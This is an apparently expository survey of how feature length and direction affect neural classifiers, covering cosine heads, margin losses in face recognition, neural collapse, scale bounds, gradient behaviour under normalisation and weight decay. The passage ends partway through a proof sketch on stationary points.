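# Feature magnitude and feature direction in neural classifiers: norm constraints, cosine heads and generalisation

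## Magnitude and direction in a classifier's last layer

A neural classifier is a network that assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one class from a fixed list. The layers before the last turn the input into a list of numbers called the feature vector. The last layer scores each class by comparing the feature vector with another list of numbers for that class, and the class with the highest score is the network's answer. All these lists are vectors, so each has a length (its magnitude) and a direction. The scores depend on the vectors' lengths and the angles between them, so training can improve the scores by aligning the vectors better or by making them longer. Since about 2017, researchers have disagreed about whether to prevent this lengthening and whether doing so helps a network generalise better.

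### The linear head and its loss

Call the feature vector h. It is the output of the network's penultimate layer, and it is usually long: Trivedi, Makantasis and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting l_p-constrained Softmax Loss*, worked with ResNet-50, a widely used image network, whose h has 2,048 entries. The ordinary last layer, the linear head, stores two things for each class k: a class vector w_k with as many entries as h, and a single number b_k, the bias. Its score for class k, the logit, is

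z_k = w_k · h + b_k

where the dot is the inner product (multiply the vectors entry by entry, then add everything up). The softmax function turns the logits of all K classes into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

p_k = exp(z_k) / [exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)]

Training then lowers the cross-entropy loss, which for a single example is −ln p, where p is the softmax probability of the true class. The loss would be zero only if p were exactly 1, which would require the true class's logit to exceed the others by an infinite amount. Some loss therefore always remains for training to reduce, even when the network already classifies every training example correctly.

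An inner product has a geometric form, and with it the logit becomes

z_k = |w_k| |h| cos θ_k + b_k

Here the bars denote Euclidean length and θ_k is the angle between h and w_k. The cosine is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. *SphereFace* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2017) used this form to analyse face recognition, and Trivedi and colleagues used it for image classifiers in general.

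### Which lengths can change the answer

If the biases are zero, the feature's length |h| multiplies every logit by the same positive number, so it cannot change the order of the classes. Doubling |h| doubles every gap between logits, which makes the probabilities more extreme.

The length of a class vector can change the predicted class, because it multiplies only that class's logit. Suppose h has a cosine of 0.6 with the vector of class 1 and 0.5 with that of class 2. If both class vectors have length 1, class 1 wins. If the class 2 vector has length 1.5 instead, the logits are 0.6|h| for class 1 and 0.75|h| for class 2, so class 2 wins at every feature length, although h is still closer in direction to the class 1 vector. In *CosFace*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2018) wrote the boundary between two classes as |w_1| cos θ_1 = |w_2| cos θ_2, which depends on the lengths of both class vectors.

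With biases, |h| can change which class wins. Suppose both class vectors have length 1, their cosines with h are 0.6 and 0.5, and only class 2 has a bias, of 0.5. The logits are then 0.6|h| and 0.5|h| + 0.5, so class 2 wins when |h| is below 5 and class 1 wins when it is above. Liu and colleagues fixed every class vector at length 1 and every bias at zero, so the angles between h and the class vectors alone decide the class.

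Many search engines score a document by the inner product of a query vector and a document vector, which correspond to h and a class vector in a classifier. Feng and Watanabe (2026), in *When Does Embedding Magnitude Matter*, proved that the query's length never changes the ranking of the documents, while a document's length can. They also pointed out that the query's length still matters in training, since it multiplies the scores that go into the softmax. Likewise, in a classifier without biases, |h| doesn't affect the predicted class but has a large effect on the loss.

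### Two ways to lower the same loss

A two-class example shows how large. Let both class vectors have length 1, leave out the biases, and take an image of class 1 whose feature has cosines 0.6 and 0.5 with the two class vectors. With two classes, the cross-entropy loss reduces to

log(1 + exp(−|h| × gap))

where the gap is the cosine with the true class minus the cosine with the other class, here 0.1. At |h| = 1 the loss is 0.644, barely better than the 0.693 of a coin toss. At |h| = 10 it is 0.313, and at |h| = 50 it is 0.0067. The probability on the true class has gone from 52% to 99.3%, and the feature has not turned by a single degree.

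If the length stays at 10 and the feature instead turns until the cosines are 0.8 and 0.3, the loss is again 0.0067. The loss depends only on the product of the length and the gap between the cosines, so multiplying the length by five has the same effect as multiplying the gap by five, which is called the magnitude-direction trade-off.

| Feature magnitude | Loss at cosines 0.6 and 0.5 | Loss at cosines 0.8 and 0.3 | Loss at cosines 0.5 and 0.6 |
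|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.644 | 0.474 | 0.744 |
| 10 | 0.313 | 0.0067 | 1.313 |
| 50 | 0.0067 | about 10⁻¹¹ | 5.007 |

The two solutions with a loss of 0.0067 can classify new images differently. If a new image of the same class has a true-class cosine 0.1 lower and an other-class cosine 0.1 higher, the better-aligned feature has cosines of 0.7 and 0.4, and the network still classifies the image correctly. The longer, less well-aligned feature has cosines of 0.5 and 0.6, as in the last column of the table, so the network misclassifies the image, with very high confidence at length 50.

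That column also shows that lengthening the feature lowers the loss only when the correct class has the larger cosine, and raises it when the wrong class does. Wang, Wang and colleagues described the expected pattern in face recognition, where ordinary softmax training gives easy images much longer features than hard ones, and the extra length compensates for mediocre cosines.

The effect is the same with more than two classes. Wang and Isola (2020) noted in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere* that, without a limit on feature length, scaling up the features can make the softmax probabilities arbitrarily sharp.

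Some of the clearest evidence that this happens in real training comes from contrastive learning, which trains a network without class labels. The network receives two altered copies of each image in a batch and has to match each copy to its partner. *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) compared this training with and without dividing each vector by its length. It measured the quality of the features with a linear probe, a new linear head trained on the frozen features to classify ImageNet photographs. Without the division, the network did better at its training task but learned worse features. It matched about 92% of the pairs, and the probe reached 57% accuracy. With the division, at the best setting, the figures were 87.8% and 64.4%.

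Feature length may not be the whole explanation, though. Chen and colleagues also varied the temperature, a number that divides the cosines before the softmax, so that a low temperature sharpens the probabilities much as a long feature does. When they lowered it from 0.1 to 0.05 with the features still normalised, matching rose to 90.5% and the probe fell to 59.7%, so sharpness alone caused a good part of the drop in probe accuracy. *Understanding Self-supervised Contrastive Learning through Supervised Objectives* (2025) later found a far wider gap, 65.98 for normalised cosine similarity against 0.43 for the raw inner product. Chen and colleagues lost only seven points, so this near-total failure is probably also partly due to the choice of temperature.

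### Neural collapse

If training improved only the angles, the best arrangement for three classes with features in a plane would put all the features of a class at one point. The three points would form an equilateral triangle centred on the origin. Any two of them would then be 120 degrees apart, with a cosine of −1/2, and each class vector would point at its class's corner.

The lowest cosine that every pair of K class vectors can share is −1/(K−1). If K vectors of length 1 all have pairwise cosine c, the squared length of their sum is K + K(K−1)c. This cannot be negative, so c is at least −1/(K−1). Ten equally separated classes can therefore be at most about 96 degrees apart, and a thousand classes just over 90 degrees.

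Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, found that ordinary networks approach this arrangement during training, and named it neural collapse. They trained 480 models from three families of image network on seven standard datasets, and kept training long after the networks had stopped making errors on the training images. Four changes happened together during that late phase. The features of each class moved closer to their average. The class averages, measured from the centre of all the features, became equally long and equally far apart in angle, with cosines approaching −1/(K−1). The class vectors lined up with the class averages. The head came to choose the class whose average was nearest.

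The definition does not fix the overall size of the arrangement, since a triangle of any size qualifies. The trade-off therefore remains even when the angles are perfect, and training can then reduce the loss only by increasing length. In the three-class picture, an image's cosines are 1 with its own class and −1/2 with the other two. If the feature and class vectors all have length 1, the loss is still 0.369. Increasing the features' length to 10 reduces the loss to about 0.0000006.

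Collapse is not a reliable sign of good generalisation, although Papyan and colleagues saw test accuracy improve as it progressed. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) describes several settings in which more collapse on the training images went with worse results on new images from the same source and on new tasks.

### What generalisation can mean

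"Better generalisation" is too vague a prize for this dispute, because a head can help with one kind and hurt another.

Classifiers are usually tested on new images of the training classes. CIFAR-10, for example, has 50,000 small training images of ten kinds of object and 10,000 more for testing. Accuracy on such a test is a weak measure of the features. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparing Classification and Feature Learning by Analyzing Their Loss Functions* that an image is classified correctly as long as its true class outscores the others. A network can therefore score perfectly even if the classes don't form tight, well-separated groups across the whole dataset.

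Tight groups matter more in transfer, where features learned on one problem are used on another. Transfer is usually measured with a linear probe. In *Neural Collapse by Design*, for instance, Koromilas, Gianakopoulos and colleagues (2026) froze their trained networks and fitted new heads for eight other image collections, including cars, flowers and pets. Face recognition in practice is an extreme case of transfer. Liu and colleagues separated closed-set testing, where everyone in the test also appears in the training data, from open-set testing, where the people are new. The class vectors are useless in an open-set test because none of them belongs to anyone in it, so the system has to compare feature vectors with each other.

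Real datasets often have thousands of images of some classes and only a handful of others, and a head may do well on average while failing on the rare classes. Researchers imitate this imbalance by removing images from some classes of a balanced dataset. In the harsher versions, the rarest class has one image for every hundred in the most common class.

Inputs can also be unfamiliar, either because noise, blur or bad weather has degraded them or because they belong to no training class. Accuracy is still the relevant measure for degraded images. But an input from outside the training classes has no correct label, so the goal is to detect that it is unfamiliar.

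Lastly, the trade-off between length and direction is relevant to delayed generalisation, or grokking, in which a network reaches perfect accuracy on its training data but does badly on test data for a long time before improving. During that time there are no training errors left to correct, but the loss can keep falling through increases in length alone.

### From faces to three views

Restricting length took hold in face recognition, where systems usually compare two faces by the cosine between their features and so ignore any length that training builds up. In 2017 Liu and colleagues fixed the class vectors at length 1 and added a margin, which requires a clear lead in angle. The same year, *NormFace* modified the softmax loss to work on cosine similarity. In 2018 Wang, Wang and colleagues normalised both the features and the class vectors and put the margin on the cosine, while *ArcFace*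 (Deng, 2018) added it to the angle. Also in 2018, *Dynamic Few-Shot Visual Learning without Forgetting* (Gidaris and Komodakis, 2018) brought the cosine into few-example learning, where a network must add a new class from as few as one to five images. The old class vectors had grown slowly over a long training run, while a separate module produced the new ones immediately, so their lengths, and therefore their scores, could differ greatly in size. Using cosines removed this mismatch. Contrastive learning had also adopted unit-length features by then, and in 2020 Chen and colleagues made the comparison described above.

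Researchers now hold three views on how to treat feature magnitude. Koromilas and colleagues would remove it, because it lets the loss fall without any improvement in the angles. Others would keep it because length carries information. Feng and Watanabe found that it can help a search system rank documents, and Draganov, Vadgama and colleagues (2025), in *On the Importance of Embedding Norms in Self-Supervised Learning*, found that unfamiliar images had shorter features even in networks whose loss used only cosines. Li and colleagues focus on the scale, the number that multiplies the cosines once the lengths are removed, and argue that its size largely determines whether training ends with accurate answers, well-arranged features, or both.

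## How a cosine head is built and trained

Like a linear head, a cosine head takes a feature vector h and one class vector w_k for each of K classes. It turns them into probabilities in five steps.

1. Divide h by its length. The result, ĥ, has length 1 and the same direction as h.
2. Divide each class vector by its own length, which gives ŵ_k.
3. Take the inner product of ĥ with each ŵ_k. Both have length 1, so this is the cosine of the angle between them.
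4. Multiply every cosine by the scale s.
5. Apply softmax.

Written as one formula, the probability of class k is

p_k = exp(s cos θ_k) / [exp(s cos θ_1) + … + exp(s cos θ_K)]

*NormFace* introduced this version of the softmax loss in face verification, the task of deciding whether two photographs show the same person.

Suppose the feature h is (3, 4), which has length 5, and the three class vectors are (2, 0), (0, 0.5) and (−3, 0). Normalising gives (0.6, 0.8) for the feature and (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0) for the class vectors, so the cosines are 0.6, 0.8 and −0.6. With a scale of s = 10, the logits are 6, 8 and −6, and the head chooses class 2 with a probability of 88%. A linear head without biases would give logits of 6, 2 and −9 and choose class 1 with a probability of 98%, because the first class vector is four times as long as the second.

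### Why the bias goes

A cosine head usually has no bias. Wang, Wang and colleagues set it to zero "for simplicity", as did Deng. A better reason is that a bias can make the classifier predict a class that isn't the closest in angle, as the earlier two-class example showed. Without a bias, the classifier always predicts the class with the smallest angle, as *Inspecting class hierarchies in classification-based metric learning models* (2023) explains for NormFace.

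In the ideal case, where a network reaches neural collapse on a balanced dataset, its class biases are all equal. Equal biases cancel in the softmax, so dropping them does not change the predicted probabilities.

### Which lengths each design removes

Some designs normalise only the features or only the class vectors. L2-constrained softmax replaces each feature vector h with αh/|h|, where α is a chosen radius, and leaves the class vectors and biases unchanged. Trivedi and colleagues tested it on general image classification with α either fixed at 1 or learned. In SphereFace, Liu and colleagues normalised only the class vectors.

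| What the head normalises | Logit of class k | What training can still lengthen |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (linear head) | \|h\| \|w_k\| cos θ_k + b_k | Features and class vectors |
| Features only | α \|w_k\| cos θ_k + b_k | Class vectors |
| Class vectors only | \|h\| cos θ_k | Each feature separately |
| Both, learned scale | s cos θ_k | One number shared by all inputs |
| Both, fixed scale | s cos θ_k | Nothing that affects the logits |

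If only the features are normalised, training can still lower its loss without improving any angle, because doubling every class vector doubles every difference between logits, just as doubling the feature vector h would. This scaling is the same for every image, though. If only the class vectors are normalised, no class can score higher just because its vector is longer, but training can still give easy images long features and hard images short ones.

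### The smallest workable scale

Cosines lie between −1 and 1, which is too narrow a range for softmax to produce confident probabilities when there are many classes. The scale widens it. To find how large s has to be, assume the best arrangement possible: every feature points exactly along its own class vector, and the class vectors are equally spread. The cosine with the true class is then 1 and, as the geometry of neural collapse requires, the cosine with every other class is −1/(K−1). Putting these into the softmax gives

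P = e^s / [e^s + (K−1) e^(−s/(K−1))]

where P is the probability of the correct class. Dividing top and bottom by e^s gives P = 1 / [1 + (K−1) e^(−sK/(K−1))], and solving for s gives

s = ((K−1)/K) · ln( (K−1)P / (1−P) )

Wang, Wang and colleagues published this as a lower bound on the scale. The bound grows only logarithmically with the number of classes, so a hundredfold increase in classes raises it by about 5. Deng trained on MS1MV2, a set of 5.8 million face images of 85,000 people, and the last row below has about as many classes.

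| Classes | s for P = 0.9 | s for P = 0.99 | Highest P at s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.0 | 6.1 | 25% |
| 100 | 6.7 | 9.1 | 2.7% |
| 1,000 | 9.1 | 11.5 | 0.27% |
| 85,000 | 13.5 | 15.9 | 0.003% |

With a thousand classes and no scale factor, a network whose features had a cosine of 1 with the correct class and 0 with every other class would still give the correct class a probability of 0.27%, and its loss would stay near 5.9.

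A low ceiling on the probability does not by itself stop a network from classifying well. In *Redesigning the Classification Layer by Randomizing the Class Representation Vectors*, Shalev, Shalev and Keshet (2020) trained cosine heads at s = 1 on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. An 18-layer network (ResNet-18) reached only 27.1% accuracy with ordinary learned class vectors, but 74.4% when they drew the class vectors at random and never updated them. The learned vectors sat close together at s = 1 and moved apart as s rose, so the learned head seems to have failed because its class vectors were crowded, not because the range of logits was narrow. A larger scale still helped the random vectors on Tiny ImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes, where accuracy rose from 47.6% at s = 1 to 54.3% at the best scale they found.

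In practice, people choose scales far above the bound, partly because real features never lie exactly on their class vectors and partly because of the margin. *Additive Margin Softmax for Face Verification* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2018) used s = 30 for about 10,600 people, where the formula gives a minimum of 11.5 for a 90% probability. Deng used s = 64.

### Margins

Ordinary softmax training only asks that the true class beat the others. A margin makes the true class's score artificially low during training, so the feature has to turn further towards its class vector to earn the same loss. Only the true class pays the penalty, and the margin disappears at test time. Three versions became standard in face recognition, and they differ in where the margin m enters:

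- SphereFace multiplies the angle, so the true class scores |h| cos(mθ).
- CosFace subtracts from the cosine, so the true class scores s(cos θ − m). Wang, Liu and colleagues proposed the same formula under the name AM-Softmax.
- ArcFace adds to the angle, so the true class scores s cos(θ + m).

SphereFace was the hardest of these to train. The function cos(mθ) falls only until θ reaches π/m and then rises again, so a feature's score would increase as it turned further from its class. Liu and colleagues therefore replaced it beyond that point with a piecewise function that keeps falling, equal to (−1)^k cos(mθ) − 2k for angles between kπ/m and (k+1)π/m. With m = 4 the penalty is so severe that they had to blend it with the plain cosine, with a weight λ on the cosine that fell from 1,000 to 5 during training. The table shows what the true class's cosine becomes under each margin.

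| Margin | At 30° from the class vector | At 60° |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| SphereFace, m = 4, unblended | −0.50 | −1.50 |
| SphereFace, m = 4, blended with λ = 5 | 0.64 | 0.17 |
| CosFace, m = 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.15 |
| ArcFace, m = 0.5 radians | 0.52 | 0.02 |

With this blending, SphereFace is fairly close to the other two. Deng later found that computing the angle directly with m = 1.35 gave results similar to the original's and avoided its convergence problems.

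SphereFace accepts a feature for class 1 only if its angle to class 1 is less than 1/m of its angle to class 2, so the gap between the two accepted regions is (m−1)/(m+1) times the angle between the class vectors. With m = 4, two classes 90 degrees apart have a gap of 54 degrees, and two classes 30 degrees apart have a gap of 18 degrees. Wang, Wang and colleagues objected that similar classes, which most need a margin, get the smallest one. CosFace uses the same margin in cosine for every pair of classes, and ArcFace uses the same margin in angle.

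Deng's comparison, which trained the same network on the same half a million faces with different losses, most clearly separates the effect of the margin from that of normalisation. On AgeDB-30, one of the verification tests, ArcFace reached 95.15%, CosFace 94.56% and SphereFace 91.70%. On Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), an easier test on which scores are nearly saturated, ArcFace and CosFace differed by 0.02 points. Normalising features and class vectors without any margin did worse than ordinary softmax on two of the three tests. *NormFace* had reported gains of 0.2 to 0.4 points on LFW from normalisation, so the effect of normalisation alone depended on the test and the set-up. In Deng's experiments, the improvement came from the margin.

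A margin also increases the scale required for training. Deng observed that features start training about 90 degrees from their class vector and end about 30 degrees from it. At 30 degrees, with 85,000 classes and the other cosines near zero, the scale must be about 16 to give the correct class a probability of 90%. ArcFace's margin reduces the cosine from 0.87 to 0.52, so the scale must be about 26 for the same probability.

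The margin also affects whether training can learn the scale s. *NormFace* learned s along with the other parameters. Wang, Liu and colleagues found that once they added a margin, s stopped increasing and the network converged very slowly, so they fixed s. This happens because all the cosines are close to zero at the start of training, so a CosFace margin of 0.35 puts the true class's logit at about −0.35s while the others stay at about 0. The loss is then roughly ln(1 + (K−1)e^(0.35s)), which grows with s, so the gradient pushes the scale down just when a large one is needed. Learned scales behave differently without a margin, and those cases are relevant to the argument that the scale matters most.

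### Class vectors that training does not learn

The class vectors don't have to be trained. Shalev and colleagues drew them at random, scaled them to length 1 and kept them fixed, so that training changed only the features. Random vectors in high dimensions are already well spread. In 512 dimensions, the cosine between two of them is typically about 0.04 in magnitude, which puts them within three degrees of a right angle.

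One argument for fixed random class vectors is that learned vectors for similar classes lay close together in the trained networks, with vehicles near other vehicles and far from animals. The closer two class vectors were, the more often the network confused the two classes, with correlations between 0.61 and 0.82 across four datasets. This doesn't show that the closeness causes the errors, since a network would confuse apples with oranges more often than apples with lorries under any head. The accuracy figures are better evidence. With inner-product logits and ResNet-18, fixed random vectors beat learned ones by 4.4 points on STL-10, a small ten-class dataset, and by about one point on CIFAR-100. With cosine logits and each method at its best scale, fixed vectors led by 1.2 points on CIFAR-100 and trailed by 1.3 on Tiny ImageNet. Learning the class vectors seems to add little accuracy on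 datasets of this size.

Koromilas and colleagues list several methods that fix the class vectors in the equally spread arrangement that neural collapse approaches, and train only the layers below. For K classes, this arrangement needs features with at least K−1 entries. A 2,048-entry feature can accommodate a thousand classes, but Deng's 512-entry face features cannot keep 85,000 people equally separated, so some unevenness is unavoidable.

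Another option is to set each class vector to the average of its class's normalised features. Koromilas and colleagues studied this for supervised contrastive learning, which trains a network to give images similar feature directions if they share a class and different ones otherwise, with no class vectors in the loss. The usual procedure then discards the last layers and fits a linear probe to the features below them, with biases and class vectors of any length. Koromilas and colleagues proved that the contrastive loss already optimises the features for a head made of class averages. In their experiments, this head matched the linear probe's accuracy and saved hours of training.

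### The gradient through the normalisation

A cosine head removes the length of h from the logits, but the length still affects how fast the network learns. The reason is in the derivative of the cosine. Write c for the cosine between h and a class vector, so that c = (ŵ · h)/|h|. Here h appears twice, in the inner product and in the length, and differentiating both gives

∂c/∂h = ŵ/|h| − (ŵ · h) h/|h|³ = (1/|h|)(ŵ − c ĥ)

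The term c ĥ is the part of ŵ that lies along h. Subtracting it leaves the part perpendicular to h, since its inner product with h is |h|c − c|h| = 0. This perpendicular part has length sin θ, so the gradient has length sin θ/|h|.

The gradient of the full loss adds up such terms, one for each class:

∂L/∂h = (s/|h|) Σ_k (p_k − y_k)(ŵ_k − cos θ_k ĥ)

where y_k is 1 for the true class and 0 for the rest. Every term is perpendicular to h, so the sum is too.

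A step directly against this gradient is at right angles to h, so by Pythagoras it makes h longer: |h_new|² = |h|² + (step length)². Plain gradient steps on a cosine loss can therefore turn h but never shorten it, as *NormFace* first pointed out. A longer h also turns more slowly, because the gradient is smaller by a factor of 1/|h| and a step of a given size turns h through an angle that is smaller by another factor of 1/|h|. Zhang, Li and Zhang (2020), in *Deep Metric Learning with Spherical Embedding*, concluded that the effective learning rate for the direction is the nominal rate divided by |h|².

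Suppose h is 60 degrees from its class vector and the learning rate is 0.1. If |h| = 1, one gradient step to increase the cosine turns h by about 5 degrees. If |h| = 10, a step at the same learning rate turns it by 0.05 degrees. The optimiser Adam rescales each step by the recent size of the gradient, which cancels one of the two factors of 1/|h|. Zhang and colleagues found that the effective learning rate is then proportional to 1/|h|.

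When a head normalises features, shorter features get larger gradients. Wang, Liu and colleagues linked this to image quality, because blurred or badly lit faces tend to have short features. They plotted gradient size against feature length for heads with and without feature normalisation, and found that the normalised head gave the larger gradient for lengths below 30, the value of their scale. Normalising features therefore gives poor images more weight in training. This helped on MegaFace, whose images are often of low quality. With a margin of 0.35, the head with feature normalisation ranked the right person first among a million others 72.5% of the time, against 70.7% without it. On LFW, which has better photographs, normalisation lowered the score in an identification test from 87.6% to 84.8%. They also warned that the gradient may become enormous for very short features.

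### What weight decay changes

The same algebra applies to the class vectors with h and w exchanged, so a normalised class vector also grows with every plain gradient step and turns more slowly as it grows. Weight decay directly counteracts this growth by shrinking every weight slightly at each step.

With learning rate η and decay λ, each step reduces |w|² by about 2ηλ|w|² and the perpendicular gradient adds η²G²/|w|², where G is the gradient that a class vector of length 1 would receive. The two balance when |w|² = G√(η/(2λ)), and at that length each step turns the vector through an angle of about ηG/|w|² = √(2ηλ). This angle depends only on the two training settings, not on the vector's original length or the size of the gradient. At a learning rate of 0.1 and a decay of 0.0005, plain gradient descent would turn each class vector by about 0.01 radians, or 0.6 degrees, per step. Without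 weight decay, the vectors keep lengthening and the effective learning rate keeps falling, so networks with normalised weights can train badly. *Normalized Direction-preserving Adam* (2017) likewise concluded that weight decay approximately removes the influence of the vector's length in ordinary gradient descent. For Adam, it proposed normalising each weight vector explicitly and optimising only its direction.

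Features are more complicated because the optimiser doesn't change them directly. It updates the weights of the layers below, which all inputs share, so a step that would lengthen one feature can shorten another. Draganov and colleagues saw this in self-supervised networks trained on cosine similarity, including SimCLR, the contrastive method described earlier, and SimSiam, which pulls matching pairs together without pushing others apart. SimSiam's features sometimes became shorter even without weight decay. With well-chosen decay, the features of both methods shortened gradually and accuracy improved, but too much decay made training collapse.

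Weight decay also takes time to act. Draganov and colleagues therefore divided all the network's initial weights by a constant, so that features started short. After 500 epochs (passes through the training data) on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, this raised SimSiam's accuracy from 62.0% to 67.2% and SimCLR's from 59.4% to 60.9%. They measured accuracy by giving each image the class of its nearest neighbours among the features. They also tried multiplying each feature's gradient by its length, which cancels the gradient's 1/|h| factor. That raised SimCLR's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 51.9% to 54.0%, but SimSiam failed to converge. The gains were larger on datasets with rare classes.

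### Penalties in place of exact normalisation

A norm constraint can also be soft, with an extra term in the loss that grows as feature lengths move away from a target. Zhang and colleagues added the average of (|h| − μ)² over each batch, where μ is the batch's mean feature length. Their losses already depended only on angles, so the penalty's purpose was to even out the effective learning rate. Its gradient is parallel to h, so it changes a feature's length but not its direction. Bringing the lengths closer together makes the features turn at more similar rates. Because μ is computed from each batch, there is no radius to choose, but the penalty also doesn't stop all the features from growing together.

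*SphereFace Revived* (2021) used a soft penalty for a different purpose, in a head where feature length still affects training. With no penalty, feature length is unconstrained, and as the penalty gets stronger, the head approaches exact normalisation. The two usual designs, free and normalised features, are therefore limiting cases of the same loss.

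## The case for removing feature magnitude

Longer feature vectors lower the loss. The case for removing magnitude is that lengthening the vectors also slows the improvement of their angles or leaves some images with poor angles.

### The loss falls quickly and the direction improves slowly

*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) analyses a two-class classifier with a single weight vector w and no bias term. The examples x stay fixed, so the classifier resembles the last layer of a network whose features have stopped changing. If the sign of every example in the second class is reversed, the classifier gets any example right when w · x is positive.

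If the data are linearly separable, meaning that some w gets every example right, gradient descent lengthens w without limit, while its direction approaches that of ŵ, the shortest vector that gives every example a score of at least 1. Of all the directions that separate the data, this one has the largest margin, so the boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest example. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) uses standard generalisation bounds to explain why directions with a large margin do well on new data.

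After t steps, the weight vector is

w(t) = ŵ ln t + ρ(t)

where ρ(t) is a remainder that stays bounded for almost every dataset. The length therefore grows like ln t, and the distance to the best direction shrinks like 1/ln t. The loss falls much faster, like 1/t.

Suppose, for example, that the remainder is at right angles to ŵ and twice as long. Then w is 16 degrees from the best direction after a thousand steps, 8 degrees after a million and 4 degrees after a trillion. Halving the angle requires squaring the number of steps. The loss falls much faster, by a factor of about a thousand between the thousandth step and the millionth.

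The shape of the loss explains both which direction w converges to and why that convergence is slow. If the loss of an example is exp(−w · x), each gradient descent step moves w along a sum of the examples, each weighted by its loss. As w grows, the examples nearest the boundary come to outweigh the others, so the steps, and eventually ŵ, become combinations of those examples. Their weights also shrink, so the steps keep getting smaller.

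The theorem requires a loss with an exponential tail, which cross-entropy has, and a small, fixed step size. Soudry and colleagues also proved a version for many classes. In one of their examples, gradient descent approached the largest margin but Adam did not, so the result depends on the optimiser. For deep networks, they proved only special cases, such as training one layer while the others stay fixed and the network's units have stopped switching on and off.

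They also trained an ordinary convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 epochs, and it behaved much as the linear theory predicts.

| Epoch | Length of last-layer weights | Training loss | Training error | Validation loss | Validation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 | 0.1 | 4% | 0.52 | 12.4% |
| 400 | 20.3 | 0.002 | 0.07% | 0.77 | 9.1% |
| 4,000 | 27.5 | 0.00003 | 0% | 1.18 | 8.9% |

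Over the last 3,600 epochs, the training loss fell almost seventyfold and the validation error fell by 0.2 points. The validation loss meanwhile rose by half, because increasing the weight norm raises the loss on every image the network still misclassifies.

This is a good argument that a falling loss is a poor guide to the angles, but a weaker one for normalising features. The weight vector is what grows in the theorem, so normalising only the features would not fix the problem. The angles also kept improving, though slowly, and there are other ways to speed them up. A follow-up, *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018), normalised the gradient so that the steps no longer shrank with the loss, which improved the rate from 1/ln t to about (ln t)/√t. Between ten thousand and a million steps, 1/ln t falls by a factor of 1.5 and (ln t)/√t by a factor of nearly 7.

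Fixing the length of w can even change the direction that minimises the loss. When the examples are fixed and w has a limited length, that direction is generally not the one with the largest margin, and the two coincide only as the length becomes very large. A real network can also move its features, which changes this result (see the section on neural collapse below).

### Easy images get long features

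A network gives each image its own feature length, and easy images tend to get the longest features. In the CosFace paper, Wang and colleagues argued that this variation weakens the constraint on the cosines.

The two-class example from earlier makes the effect measurable. The rate at which its loss falls as the gap between the two cosines widens is

|h| / (1 + exp(|h| × gap))

This rate measures how strongly training pushes the network to improve the angle. The table compares an easy image, which the network classifies correctly by a small gap, with a hard one, which it misclassifies by the same gap.

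| Image | Feature length | Gap | Pressure on the angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, free length | 50 | 0.1 | 0.33 |
| Hard, free length | 1 | −0.1 | 0.52 |
| Easy, fixed length | 10 | 0.1 | 2.7 |
| Hard, fixed length | 10 | −0.1 | 7.3 |

The easy image's loss is almost zero because its feature is long, so little pressure remains even though the gap is only 0.1. Training can lower the hard image's loss by shortening its feature without changing its angle, and the short feature then also gets little pressure. A higher learning rate could make up for the smaller numbers in the first two rows, but it would not change the ratio between them. The hard image gets 1.6 times the pressure of the easy one with free lengths, and 2.7 times with a shared length.

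Wang and colleagues also found that, at the start of training, a margin pushes down unconstrained feature lengths, just as it pushes down a learned scale. The network can therefore begin by shrinking its features instead of changing their direction. For this reason, Wang and colleagues regarded feature normalisation as critical when training from scratch with a margin.

Both points rest on reasoning about gradients, and the face-recognition results only partly support them. As the previous section described, normalising features helped on the poor-quality photographs of MegaFace and hurt on the better ones of LFW. The reasoning applies best when the system compares faces by cosine at test time, which ignores length, because any loss reduction that came from length does not help the comparison.

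### Neural collapse on the sphere

Theorists often use the unconstrained features model to find out where training would end if feature length were fixed. The model leaves out the network, treats each training image's feature as a free variable, and minimises the loss directly over those features and the class vectors. The justification is that large networks are flexible enough to produce almost any features for their training images.

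Yaras, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Collapse with Normalized Features*, applied this model to a cosine head, with every feature and class vector on the unit sphere, a fixed scale s, no biases and equally many images per class. If the features have at least as many entries as there are classes, the average loss can never be lower than

ln( 1 + (K−1) e^(−sK/(K−1)) )

and it reaches this value only at neural collapse. The scale changes the value of the lowest loss but not the arrangement that attains it.

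A short derivation shows why. Let w̄ be the average of the class vectors, and take an image of class k with feature h.

1. Replacing the K−1 wrong-class logits by their average can only lower the loss, because the exponential function is convex. The loss then depends on a single number, (w_k − w̄) · h.
2. Replacing that number by its average over all images can also only lower the loss, again by convexity.
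3. Since h has length 1, the number is at most |w_k − w̄|. The average of |w_k − w̄|² over the classes is 1 − |w̄|², which is at most 1. Putting in 1 gives the bound.

Reaching the bound requires equality in each of these steps. The class vectors must then sum to zero, each feature must equal its class vector, and every wrong-class cosine must be −1/(K−1). Together, these conditions describe neural collapse.

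Yaras and colleagues credited this first result largely to earlier work. Their own contribution was to prove that the problem has no other local minima if the features have more entries than there are classes and the scale is not too large. For a 512-entry feature and ten classes, the limit on the scale is 1,020, far above any useful value. Every other point where the gradient vanishes is a strict saddle, where the loss curves downwards in at least one direction. Gradient methods with a random start escape such points.

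The proof looks for that downward direction by splitting the curvature of the loss into three parts. One comes from the softmax loss itself, is never negative and grows with s². Another comes from moving features and class vectors together, can be negative and grows with s. The last comes from the curvature of the sphere. The stationary points other than neural collapse then fall into two groups:

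- At some of them the sphere's contribution vanishes. A suitable joint movement makes the second part negative, and it outweighs the first part as long as s is not too large.
- At the rest, the spare dimension in the feature space allows a movement for which the first part vanishes. The second part is again negative and outweighs the sphere's contribution.

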